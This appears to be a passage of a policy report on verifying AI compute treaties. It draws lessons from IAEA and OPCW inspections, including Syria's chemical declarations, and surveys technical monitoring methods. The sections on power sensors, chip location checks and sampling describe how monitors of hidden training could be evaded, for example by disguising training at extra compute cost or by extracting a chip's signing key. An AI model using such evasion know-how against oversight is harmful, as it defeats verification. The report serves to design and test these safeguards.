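The IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, and more than 140 states have since brought one into force. It requires a state to declare uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment and the use of every building on a nuclear site, as well as nuclear material. An inspector can compare these details with one another and, for example, ask a country why it makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant.

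The protocol also gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and lets them take environmental samples there. They are not allowed to check all the extra information "mechanistically or systematically", so they have to choose where to look.

The wording of the IAEA's annual conclusions depends on these powers. If a state has only the standard agreement, the Agency will normally conclude at most that the state's declared material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol and the Agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. An AI inspectorate should likewise distinguish between having counted the declared chips and having found no sign of others, which is a much broader claim. Neither finding would rule out a well-hidden site.

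### Syria's chemical declaration

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a nerve agent attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to al-bab (2025), a website on Arab affairs.

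A joint OPCW-UN mission worked in Syria from October 2013 to September 2014 (Trapp, 2015, *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*). The declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. As al-bab points out, the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, though some people on social media took the destruction to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

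From 2014, a team of OPCW specialists questioned Syrian officials, took samples and compared the results with Syria's declaration. Bashar al-Assad's government amended the declaration repeatedly and admitted that the original was incomplete. Each amendment filled a gap but also gave inspectors another reason to doubt the previous version. Questions remained open in late 2020 after more than 20 meetings, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020).

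In July 2020 the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities and resolve every open issue. Syria did none of this, and the full membership suspended its voting rights in April 2021. Members later voted for collective measures to stop exports of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria, partly because of the faulty declaration. The Syrian government protested the vote (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Damascus 'Rejects' Watchdog Vote Curbing Chemical Exports to Syria*).

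When Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's obligations stayed the same, so the new government inherited a declaration it hadn't written and couldn't fully explain. Inspectors returned in March 2025, and samples they took the next month contained signs of nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared munitions and thousands of pages of documents at undeclared sites in the north and centre of the country. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 ground-launched munitions and said they matched weapons used in attacks in 2017 and 2013, the news site Arab 48 (2026) reported.

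Syria amended its declaration again in June. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), it added a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July. In August inspectors checked the stock against the new declaration and watched Syria destroy 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed there under OPCW verification since 2014. The other 12 bombs in the Syrian mission's count may still be in storage, or inspectors may have classified them differently.

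The last detailed OPCW figures come from before the June amendment:

| Subject | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Issues with the original declaration | 26 raised since 2014, 7 resolved, 19 open | May 2026 |
| Declared locations | 26 | May 2026 |
| Other locations possibly linked to chemical weapons | More than 100 | May 2026 |
| Locations that inspectors had visited since March 2025 | More than 20 | May 2026 |
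| Visited locations that Syria may have to declare | At least 4 | May 2026 |
| Bombs destroyed under verification | 42 | August 2026 |

At that point the OPCW still could not call the declaration "accurate and complete", according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In early November a team found what looked like more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, Ibrahim (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

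The finds strongly support the doubts that OPCW inspectors had about Syria's declaration for more than a decade before the change of government. Russia, Assad's former ally, has accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame and said that others should examine the finds carefully (the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). Syria's new rulers have a reason to discredit the old ones, but the inspectors took their own samples and checked the inventories themselves.

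Even a state that is willing to complete its declaration can be unable to find everything. In January 2026 investigators began looking into the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW. Syria's foreign minister has also said that the Assad government hid or destroyed records.

The IAEA has separately reported that Assad's government held undeclared nuclear material, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Syria was under IAEA safeguards throughout.

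### What a state may keep from inspectors

Inspections can expose secrets unrelated to a violation. In 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. According to an article in War on the Rocks, both numbers were based on political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not on seismology, since inspectors might catch a hidden test but could also spy. The treaty signed that year still allowed underground tests.

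Later treaties tried to reduce this conflict through managed access, which lets the inspected state protect sensitive things while inspectors check what they came to check. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. It may also limit a chemical analysis to whether banned or controlled substances are present, so that inspectors don't learn the rest of a company's recipe.

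The Additional Protocol allows similar arrangements to protect commercial secrets and information that could help someone build a bomb, provided the IAEA can still get credible assurance that there is no undeclared material. The IAEA's standard agreement also lets a state show inspectors especially sensitive plant designs on its own premises instead of sending copies to the agency in Vienna.

Copying the chemical rules directly would cause problems in a data centre, because logging off the computers could hide the evidence an AI inspector needs. The limited chemical test is a better model because it gives a narrow answer and reveals little else. The article in War on the Rocks calls this property "filterability" and suggests that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but notes that nobody has shown that this would work for AI computing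 against a determined government.

Declarations need a separate rule for military use. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military purpose that the treaty permits, such as submarine fuel. The state must first agree on arrangements with the Agency and keep the Agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The Agency does not receive classified information about the military activity. A compute treaty could apply the same approach to State A's sixth site, requiring State A to declare the number of chips but not what the army did with them.

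### Who decides that a constitution forbids a search?

A treaty party normally cannot use its own law as an excuse for not complying, but the Chemical Weapons Convention makes an allowance for domestic law. In a challenge inspection, which another party requests because it suspects a violation, the inspected state must allow the greatest degree of access "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights or searches and seizures.

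The allowance refers to constitutional obligations, so an ordinary secrecy statute should not qualify. A state may not use the allowance to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern by other means. For example, a state that kept inspectors out of one laboratory might offer them records or let them take samples outside it.

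When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, for example, it required the government to obtain a warrant if a site's owner refused entry. A routine inspection needs only an administrative warrant, but a challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. If a judge refused to issue the warrant, that would settle the constitutional question of whether inspectors may enter over the owner's objections, but not whether the United States had met its treaty duty to offer other evidence.

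American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention lets a state protect its security through managed access, but gives it no general right to turn inspectors away. A presidential refusal would therefore be hard to reconcile with the convention.

In practice, the inspected state decides first how much access its constitution allows, because it controls entry to the site. Under the approach in *Diallo*, its courts deserve deference on what its constitution means. The Executive Council can still consider whether the remaining access was good enough when it reviews the inspectors' report, since that is a question about the treaty. A compute treaty should require states to identify any constitutional obstacle when they join and to set up a warrant procedure with a deadline. Otherwise, it will be hard to tell whether a state that reports a constitutional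 problem only when inspectors arrive has just discovered it or is hiding something.

### Why nobody requests challenge inspections

Under the convention's challenge procedure, any party can ask for an inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Yet no party is known to have used the procedure since the convention took effect in 1997.

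An accusing government risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and it may have to reveal how it learned about the site. The accused state might retaliate with its own request. Delay is another problem, since the inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let inspectors inside the site. Parties also have less confrontational options, such as asking for clarification, and the OPCW dealt with Syria through special missions instead.

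*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) emphasises politics, observing that states don't request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. This fits Assad's Syria, which Russia supported, but it doesn't explain every case, because states without such protection have also escaped challenge inspections.

An unused procedure may still deter some cheating, but a potential violator has less to fear after almost thirty years without a request. The IAEA's special inspections differ because the Agency itself can request them. It requested one in North Korea, and although North Korea never allowed the inspection, its refusal helped establish that it was not cooperating.

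### What other arms control treaties provide for

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors used a dataset from the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They compared who carries out inspections and what tools the inspectors have.

In treaties between two states, the parties' own officials do the inspecting 95% of the time. For example, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Treaties with more members use inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a large AI treaty should therefore have its own inspectorate, since a neutral body would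 avoid hundreds of separate arrangements and its findings would be harder to dismiss as political. However, more than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties did not use institutional inspectors, which weakens the precedent for an AI inspectorate.

All ten clauses that ban interference with a state's satellites and other national technical means are in two-party treaties, as are all seven clauses that ban hiding activities from them. An AI treaty with many parties that protected this kind of monitoring would be new. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own officials do. These figures show how governments have designed treaties, but not which designs caught more violations.

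The analysis also identifies three ways in which AI differs from older subjects of arms control:

- **Civilian uses.** Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.
- **Staff.** International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits most staff to seven years.
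- **Speed.** The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

The contrast over civilian uses is overstated. Chlorine, which Assad's forces used as a weapon, also purifies drinking water, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans such chemicals only when they are intended as weapons. A treaty that limited FLOP would avoid some judgments about which models are dangerous, but it would miss dangerous models below the limit. Industry pay and the speed of change in AI are harder to overcome. An inspectorate that can't hire people who understand a new training method will struggle to tell whether a company has left something out of its records.

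Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring, with site visits when something looks wrong. Unusual patterns in computing would trigger some inspections automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. This would remove one political obstacle, but the parties would still have to agree on what counts as unusual, and a state with a powerful patron could dispute that definition instead.

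### What a finding does, and who must prove it

Inspectors report what they find, and governments decide what to do about it. IAEA inspectors report to the Director General, who takes a possible violation to the Board of Governors. The Board can find a state in breach of its agreement, demand a remedy, suspend IAEA assistance to it and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions. OPCW staff report to the organisation's member states, which vote on how to respond.

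The most important rule on proof, paragraph 19 of the IAEA's standard agreement, lets the Board act if the Agency "is not able to verify" that a state has not diverted material to weapons. The Board doesn't have to find that diversion occurred. It must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board made this finding about North Korea in April 1993, when nobody could say how much plutonium was missing. A state can normally take a dispute about its agreement to arbitration, but not a dispute about this finding.

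A state has to keep accounts, provide access and answer reasonable questions. It doesn't have to prove that it has no secret sites, which would be impossible. Inspectors need something specific to ask about, such as a mismatch in samples or a satellite image. If the state then refuses to cooperate, they can report that they could not verify its declaration, without claiming to know what it is hiding.

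Accusing a state of using chemical weapons requires more evidence than finding its declaration incomplete. When OPCW investigators said in 2020 that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons, they applied the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" and relied on evidence about particular attacks. The OPCW based its finding that Syria's declaration was not accurate and complete on unexplained gaps, and did not need to establish where any hidden weapons were.

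An AI treaty should distinguish between failing to verify a declaration and finding a violation. If State A's chips and records don't match and it won't explain why, the inspectorate should be free to withhold its assurance. But it should need positive evidence to report that State A carried out a prohibited training run. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some governments treated unanswered questions about its weapons as proof of hidden programmes, and inspectors later found no active ones.

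## Checking declared AI chips and training, and finding undeclared ones

An inspectorate needs ways to examine both State A's chips and its records before it can report whether they match. Counting the chips is simple if State A lets inspectors in. Finding out what the chips did last month is much harder, because a chip looks the same from outside whether it is training a model or running a finished one to answer users' questions (inference).

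Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mainly from the American research institute RAND, break the problem into four goals. An inspectorate would have to confirm that:

- declared training runs happened as State A described them;
- those runs complied with the rules;
- the chips at declared sites did no undeclared work;
- State A has no undeclared data centres, or scattered collections of chips large enough for a violation.

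### Why the weakest check sets the strength of the whole

A government that wants to train a prohibited model needs only one way to do it, and would choose the one inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false account of a declared training run, a 90% chance of catching undeclared work on declared chips, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, a government that knew these odds would build the hidden site. Spending more on checking declared runs would not raise its 30% risk of being caught.

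Methods that serve the same goal reinforce one another. If three methods each have a 30% chance of revealing a hidden site, and they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, which they describe as "largely independent": security features in chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle serve all four goals. The chance of missing a site would be higher than 34% if one weakness affected several methods, which is a real possibility where the same government controls the building, the staff and the electricity.

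The table lists these layers along with some simpler methods.

| Method | What it tests | What inspectors learn | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running training | Whether a declared run happened as described | Ideally, only whether the results match | Proposed |
| Security features in chips | What a chip ran, or where it is | Ideally, only a signed summary | Basic versions exist, but may not withstand a determined state |
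| Counting and sealing | The number and location of declared chips | Site layout, chip models and quantities | Usable now, with access |
| Network taps | Whether a cluster did only its declared work | Possibly model data, unless a trusted computer does the analysis | Proposed |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training when they should not be | When the chips work and how hard | Prototype |
| Limits on links between chips | Whether a group of chips can join a large run | Wiring and traffic volumes | Proposed, mostly with existing parts |
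| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any of the four goals | Whatever staff know and will tell | Established in other fields |
| Satellite images and power supply | The size of known sites, and whether others exist | Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | In use |
| Chip sales records | Whether a state has more chips than it declared | Suppliers' customers and shipments | In use for rough estimates |
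| National intelligence | Any of the four goals | Depends on the source | In use by governments |

Baker and colleagues consider only activity that uses thousands of chips for several months. The hidden stock of 2,000 H100s in the running example, which needs almost five months to reach 10^25 FLOP, falls near the bottom of that range.

### Re-running part of a declared training run

Suppose a company in State A declares a licensed training run of 10^25 FLOP. At regular intervals during training, its software saves a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint, and records the data and code used since the last one. The company gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint as training proceeds, so they would notice if it later substituted a different one.

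Inspectors then pick some of the intervals at random. A separate cluster that both sides trust loads the checkpoint from the start of each chosen interval, repeats the training with the declared data and code, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If they match, inspectors have good evidence that the company's description is true for that part of the run.

Re-running a sample of a training run takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. If the run is divided into 1,000 intervals of 10^22 FLOP each, repeating 30 of them takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the original. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish in about nine days. If the company had misdescribed 100 of the intervals, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it had misdescribed only ten, the chance would fall to about 26%.

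The company has to put its model, data and code into the trusted cluster, even though inspectors need to see only whether the results match. If the cluster leaked, the company could lose its most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, calls the necessary shared infrastructure "a tall order".

Honest results may also differ slightly because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and these differences can grow during training. Inspectors must tolerate some mismatch, but a generous tolerance makes a false record easier to pass off as true. Baker and colleagues also list better tests for deceptive code and data as an unsolved research problem.

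Chips could instead produce the evidence themselves. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved software, which could then record the chip's work for confidential analysis. Confidential Computing, which Nvidia already offers on some chips, isolates a program and its data so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

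However, inspectors would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. China might worry about a hidden back door in an American company's chips, and Washington would worry about one in Huawei's. Checking that a finished chip matches its published design is another problem on Baker and colleagues' research list. States might also have to replace older chips that lack good security, which would be very expensive for a country with 200,000 of them.

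### Checking that the declared run complied

To check compliance with a compute limit, inspectors mainly need to confirm that the description of the training run is accurate. Once they know the code, the data and the number of training steps, they can calculate the total FLOP under the treaty's counting rules and compare it with State A's licence.

Rules about what a model can do need further checks. Suppose the licence bars a company from releasing a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. Inspectors would have to test the model the company intends to release, without stealing it or showing the company the test questions. They could run the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. They could later compare digital fingerprints of the tested and deployed models to see whether the parameters are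 the same.

A Lawfare article explains how one party can run agreed code on its private data and show the result, while the other confirms that the right code ran on the right data without seeing the data. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of this for AI models soon, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They also suggested that an AI system trusted by both governments could examine secret material and report only whether it complies. Each side would then have to trust a model that the other might have influenced.

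Inspectors can confirm a model's test score, but the score means little if the questions are a poor guide to whether the model is dangerous. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that proving a training run stayed below a compute limit does not prove that the limit keeps anyone safe.

### Counting chips and checking a sample

To find undeclared work at declared sites, inspectors first need to know how many chips are there. State A would give them a list of buildings, chip models and serial numbers. The inspectors would then visit, count the chips, check the serial numbers against the list, and install cameras and seals to show whether anyone later removed a chip. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that governments could do this immediately. These inspections would reveal the size and layout of a site but nothing about a company's models.

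Checking what each server does takes longer, so inspectors would sample. Suppose State A declares 10,000 servers and has misdescribed 100 of them, perhaps by listing them as weather-forecasting machines when they train AI models. If inspectors check 300 servers at random, each misdescribed server has a 3% chance of being in the sample and a 97% chance of escaping. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

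1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%.

If State A had misdescribed only ten servers, inspectors checking the same sample of 300 would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one. They would need to check about 2,600 to bring that chance back to 95%.

Whether ten servers matter depends on the treaty's limit. If each server holds eight H100s, 100 servers would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, while ten would need ten years. Inspectors can therefore calculate the smallest number of servers that could exceed the limit in a given period, then choose a sample large enough to find a group of that size.

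The 95% figure holds only if inspectors choose the servers themselves, State A cannot correct a server after learning of their choice, and checks always detect false descriptions. If checks detected false descriptions only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 would fall to about 78%. As with nuclear containers, a sample cannot include a server missing from the list.

Chips could also help show where they are. In a delay-based location check, trusted servers in known places send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as highly effective and not invasive, but new to export control. Scher and Thiergart say its main weakness is the secret key the chip uses to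 sign its reply. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Even a full count of chips doesn't show what they computed. In compute accounting, an operator keeps a register of everything its chips did, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The operator then has to show that the remaining unverified chip time is too short for a prohibited run.

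To rule out an undeclared training run, inspectors can leave only a very small share of chip time unexplained. At the speeds assumed earlier, State A's 200,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use only 0.4% of that, so inspectors would have to account for 99.6% of the chips' time. For a single site with 40,000 chips, they would have to account for 98%. Few companies could explain their computer use that precisely today, even if they had nothing to hide.

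Re-running could verify many of the register's entries, but it cannot show that the register is complete. To check for missing entries, inspectors need an independent measure of how much work the chips did, which network taps and power sensors could provide.

A network tap copies the data that chips exchange over their cables. During training, chips share adjustments to the model's parameters, so a trusted computer could check whether the traffic fits the declared run. Operators could add some taps to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware beside the chip. The traffic may contain enough to reconstruct parts of a model, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the devices and analyse the data confidentially. Nobody has solved the central research problem of proving from the traffic that a cluster did only what its operator declared.

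In a related design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor sits next to each AI chip. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Both sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of 20 mechanisms, still listed FlexHEG as a priority for research funding.

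Inspectors could also reduce what they have to verify by preventing chips from joining a large training run. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection is enough to send users text answers, which contain little data, but training across groups would require repeatedly exchanging adjustments for every parameter, which come to about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. A single group of 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

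This method requires inspectors to see the cables but not any code, and Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. The method is useful only as long as training needs fast links. Researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the permitted speed, which could eventually interfere with ordinary services.

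### What power sensors detected in 2026

Training also leaves a pattern in a data centre's electricity use. At each step, the chips draw less power while they exchange results than while they calculate. In a large run, this cycle repeats about once a second. Inspectors can measure it with a sensor clamped around a power cable, without relying on the operator's software.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested such a sensor on one Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current during permitted work (inference and idling) and fitted a statistical model to those recordings alone. The model flagged anything that looked different, so it did not need examples of prohibited training or of ways to disguise it. It caught all 188 episodes of training that he hid in a day of declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds.

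Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether AI training could be detected with a meter on a whole data centre's power supply, which would be far easier to install than thousands of separate sensors. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one's power use and searched it for the training cycle, allowing for drift in the cycle's speed. In the simulation, two meter readings a second were enough to detect training.

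Kimpson also summarises two other 2026 studies. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current to a chip, while Rahman and Tajdari used chips' own readings of power and activity, covering nine chip types.

| Experiment | Undisguised training | Disguised training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson, one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected | At least 99.9% | One in 8.8 hours of permitted work |
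| Gargiulo and Kulp, one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected in the hardest cases, or at least 98% with a second test | Included in the accuracy figure |
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | 98% accuracy | As low as 43% detected | Included in the accuracy figure |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated data centre | At least 96% of runs detected | 27% of five-minute windows in the worst case, but at least 87% of runs over a day | 1% per window, or 0.1% per run over a day |

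False alarm rates matter more at the scale of a treaty than in the laboratory. If inspectors put Kimpson's monitor on each of State A's 200,000 chips and it performed as it did in his test, they would get more than 22,000 false alarms an hour. His rate comes from a single alarm, so the true figure could be quite different. Inspectors could look for patterns across many chips, because a large run would use thousands of them at once. Even the data centre meter, with an error rate of 1% per five-minute window, would give about three false alarms a day at each site, which is a good reason to judge a full day's readings together.

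Kimpson's method also needs to start from an accurate recording of permitted work. When he left some of that work out, the monitor sometimes stayed in alarm almost constantly, so inspectors would at least know something was wrong. Other faults in the recording made the monitor miss all 188 episodes without raising any alarm. Inspectors could test a monitor by giving it some known training. A working monitor flagged all of it, while one faulty monitor flagged only 0.17%. But this test would not expose every kind of faulty recording.

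Even a successful disguise can greatly increase the compute a training run needs. In Kimpson and colleagues' small-scale training tests, the only disguise that defeated the data centre meter required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. At that rate, a developer who wanted the results of a 10^25 FLOP run would have to perform roughly 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That would take more chips, or a longer run that gives inspectors more time to notice it. Nobody yet knows whether disguising the training of a frontier model would require the same proportion of extra compute.

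Scher and Thiergart expected that training would be hard to identify from power use if a state tried to hide it. The newer results are encouraging, but Kimpson's test model had only 168 million parameters, about 4,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V3, and the data centre was a simulation. The meter also responds to any regular cycle in power use, so some ordinary computing would look like training. The next useful experiment would have one team try to hide a training run on a real cluster while another team tries to find it.

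### What outsiders could measure at Horinger

None of these devices can detect anything at a site that inspectors don't know about. To look for undeclared sites, the other parties would have to start by observing from outside. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the best public examples of a site measured this way.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips and that its computing equipment uses 170 megawatts. Neither number came from an official declaration. Researchers estimated the buildings' power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the equipment can remove, and nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat.

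Xataka, a Spanish technology site, reports in *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* that this capacity came to 286 megawatts for four buildings. The researchers compared it with the capacity of the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). They then reduced the figure because companies in the area reportedly fill only about 76% of their server racks, and left out a building that was not yet running. From Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were inside.

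The images also show when the site grew. In June 2025 the researchers saw coloured smears over some of the fans, a sign that the blades were turning, and concluded that the first building was operating. They estimated the site's computing power at 19,000 H100-equivalents that month, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. If China had declared the site empty in the summer of 2026, anyone with recent commercial images could have shown that the declaration was false.

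Outside measurement is much less useful for checking an exact number. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, about 80% of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that means about 120 to 240 megawatts. If the chip count were off by the same factor, the site could have between 58,000 and 113,000 H100-equivalents, so the images would be consistent with a declaration of either 60,000 or 110,000. The researchers could also be wrong about the type of chip or how full the racks are.

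The method has performed better than that in the few cases where Epoch AI could test it. Its cooling estimates almost exactly matched the true capacity at two sites, and elsewhere its power estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts.

The images cannot show what the chips are doing. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites Huawei documents indicating that the site has servers designed for training and running large models. An inspector would still have to go inside to learn how much of the site was being used for training.

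### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Huawei had announced the Horinger project, so Epoch AI knew where to look. Epoch AI finds most sites through company statements, news reports and other databases, and sometimes comes across one while studying another site. A government hiding a data centre would try to avoid leaving such leads.

Analysts can search an area for sites with cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. In the United States they can also look up building and air quality permits, which often list the generators, but many other countries don't publish these documents. A compute treaty could fill some of that gap by giving inspectors access to records of large electricity connections. Inspectors could then ask State A to explain any large customer that was not on its list.

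Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database concentrates on large, recent sites, mainly in the United States, so a government agency that searched everywhere would probably find more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its method but not detailed instructions for analysing the images. A treaty body would need such instructions so that analysts from rival countries could check one another's work.

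Small sites are the main difficulty. Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing capacity, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 megawatts and 2,000 would need about 4, well within the range of an ordinary factory's power use. Some data centres also have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment.

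*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, uses 10,000 H100-equivalents as the size of site that outsiders can detect. It acknowledges that this number rests on a single analysis and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. A site of that size could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about a month. Satellite searches alone therefore provide little assurance about State A's limit, though they would be more useful for a treaty that covered only runs a hundred times larger.

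### Following the chips instead

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hope to find secret buildings. Several small sites can train a model together, so a search for one large site might miss them all, while advanced chips come from very few factories. The calculation resembles a nuclear inspector's accounts:

chips that should be in State A = chips made there + imports − exports − scrapped chips.

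Suppose suppliers' records show that State A received 260,000 H100-equivalents, and its own records show that it exported 20,000 and scrapped 10,000. It should have 230,000 left. If it declares 200,000, inspectors can ask it to account for the other 30,000, even if they don't know where those chips are. That many chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about ten days.

The records are reliable only if sellers know where their chips end up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and press investigations to identify nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had reached China by the end of 2025 in breach of US export controls or had gone missing. Because much smuggling goes undetected, it estimates the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

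Sales records could not confirm that China's declaration was complete, because they leave an uncertainty of more than a million H100-equivalents. They would work better for chips made after a treaty took effect, because inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its first owner. Older chips would gradually matter less as they wore out or fell behind newer ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government also needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, under which sellers and cloud companies would have to identify their clients.

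Intelligence agencies can look for what public records leave out. They can intercept communications, recruit sources and break into computer networks without the other state's permission. Baker and colleagues note that these methods are adversarial, that nobody outside government knows how well they would work on AI, and that other parties cannot easily check the results. Given the intelligence failures over Iraq, an inspectorate should use foreign intelligence to decide where to look but base its reports on its own inspections.

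### Asking the people who would know

A large training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, and some of them may be willing to talk. Inspectors could interview staff separately, then compare their answers with one another and with the site's records. If an engineer says her team spent March on a new model but the register shows the chips idle that month, inspectors have found an important discrepancy. IAEA teams also used interviews in South Africa, and interviews can expose a violation of any of the four goals.

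A whistleblower programme gives staff a protected way to approach inspectors on their own initiative. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping reports confidential and limiting them to possible treaty violations, so that employees aren't free to hand over trade secrets. Whistleblowers are harder to protect when their own government is breaking the treaty, because it also controls the police and the courts. A treaty might have to offer them and their families a safe home abroad.

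The more people know about a violation, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is about 87%. With 20 people, it is only about 18%. Both figures are probably too high for a secret state project, because a government would choose people it trusted and might frighten the rest. AI agents already do much of the work at leading laboratories, which may reduce the number of people needed for a hidden training run.

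Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how effective they would be. Better lie detection might help, but governments could easily abuse it.

### How much is ready

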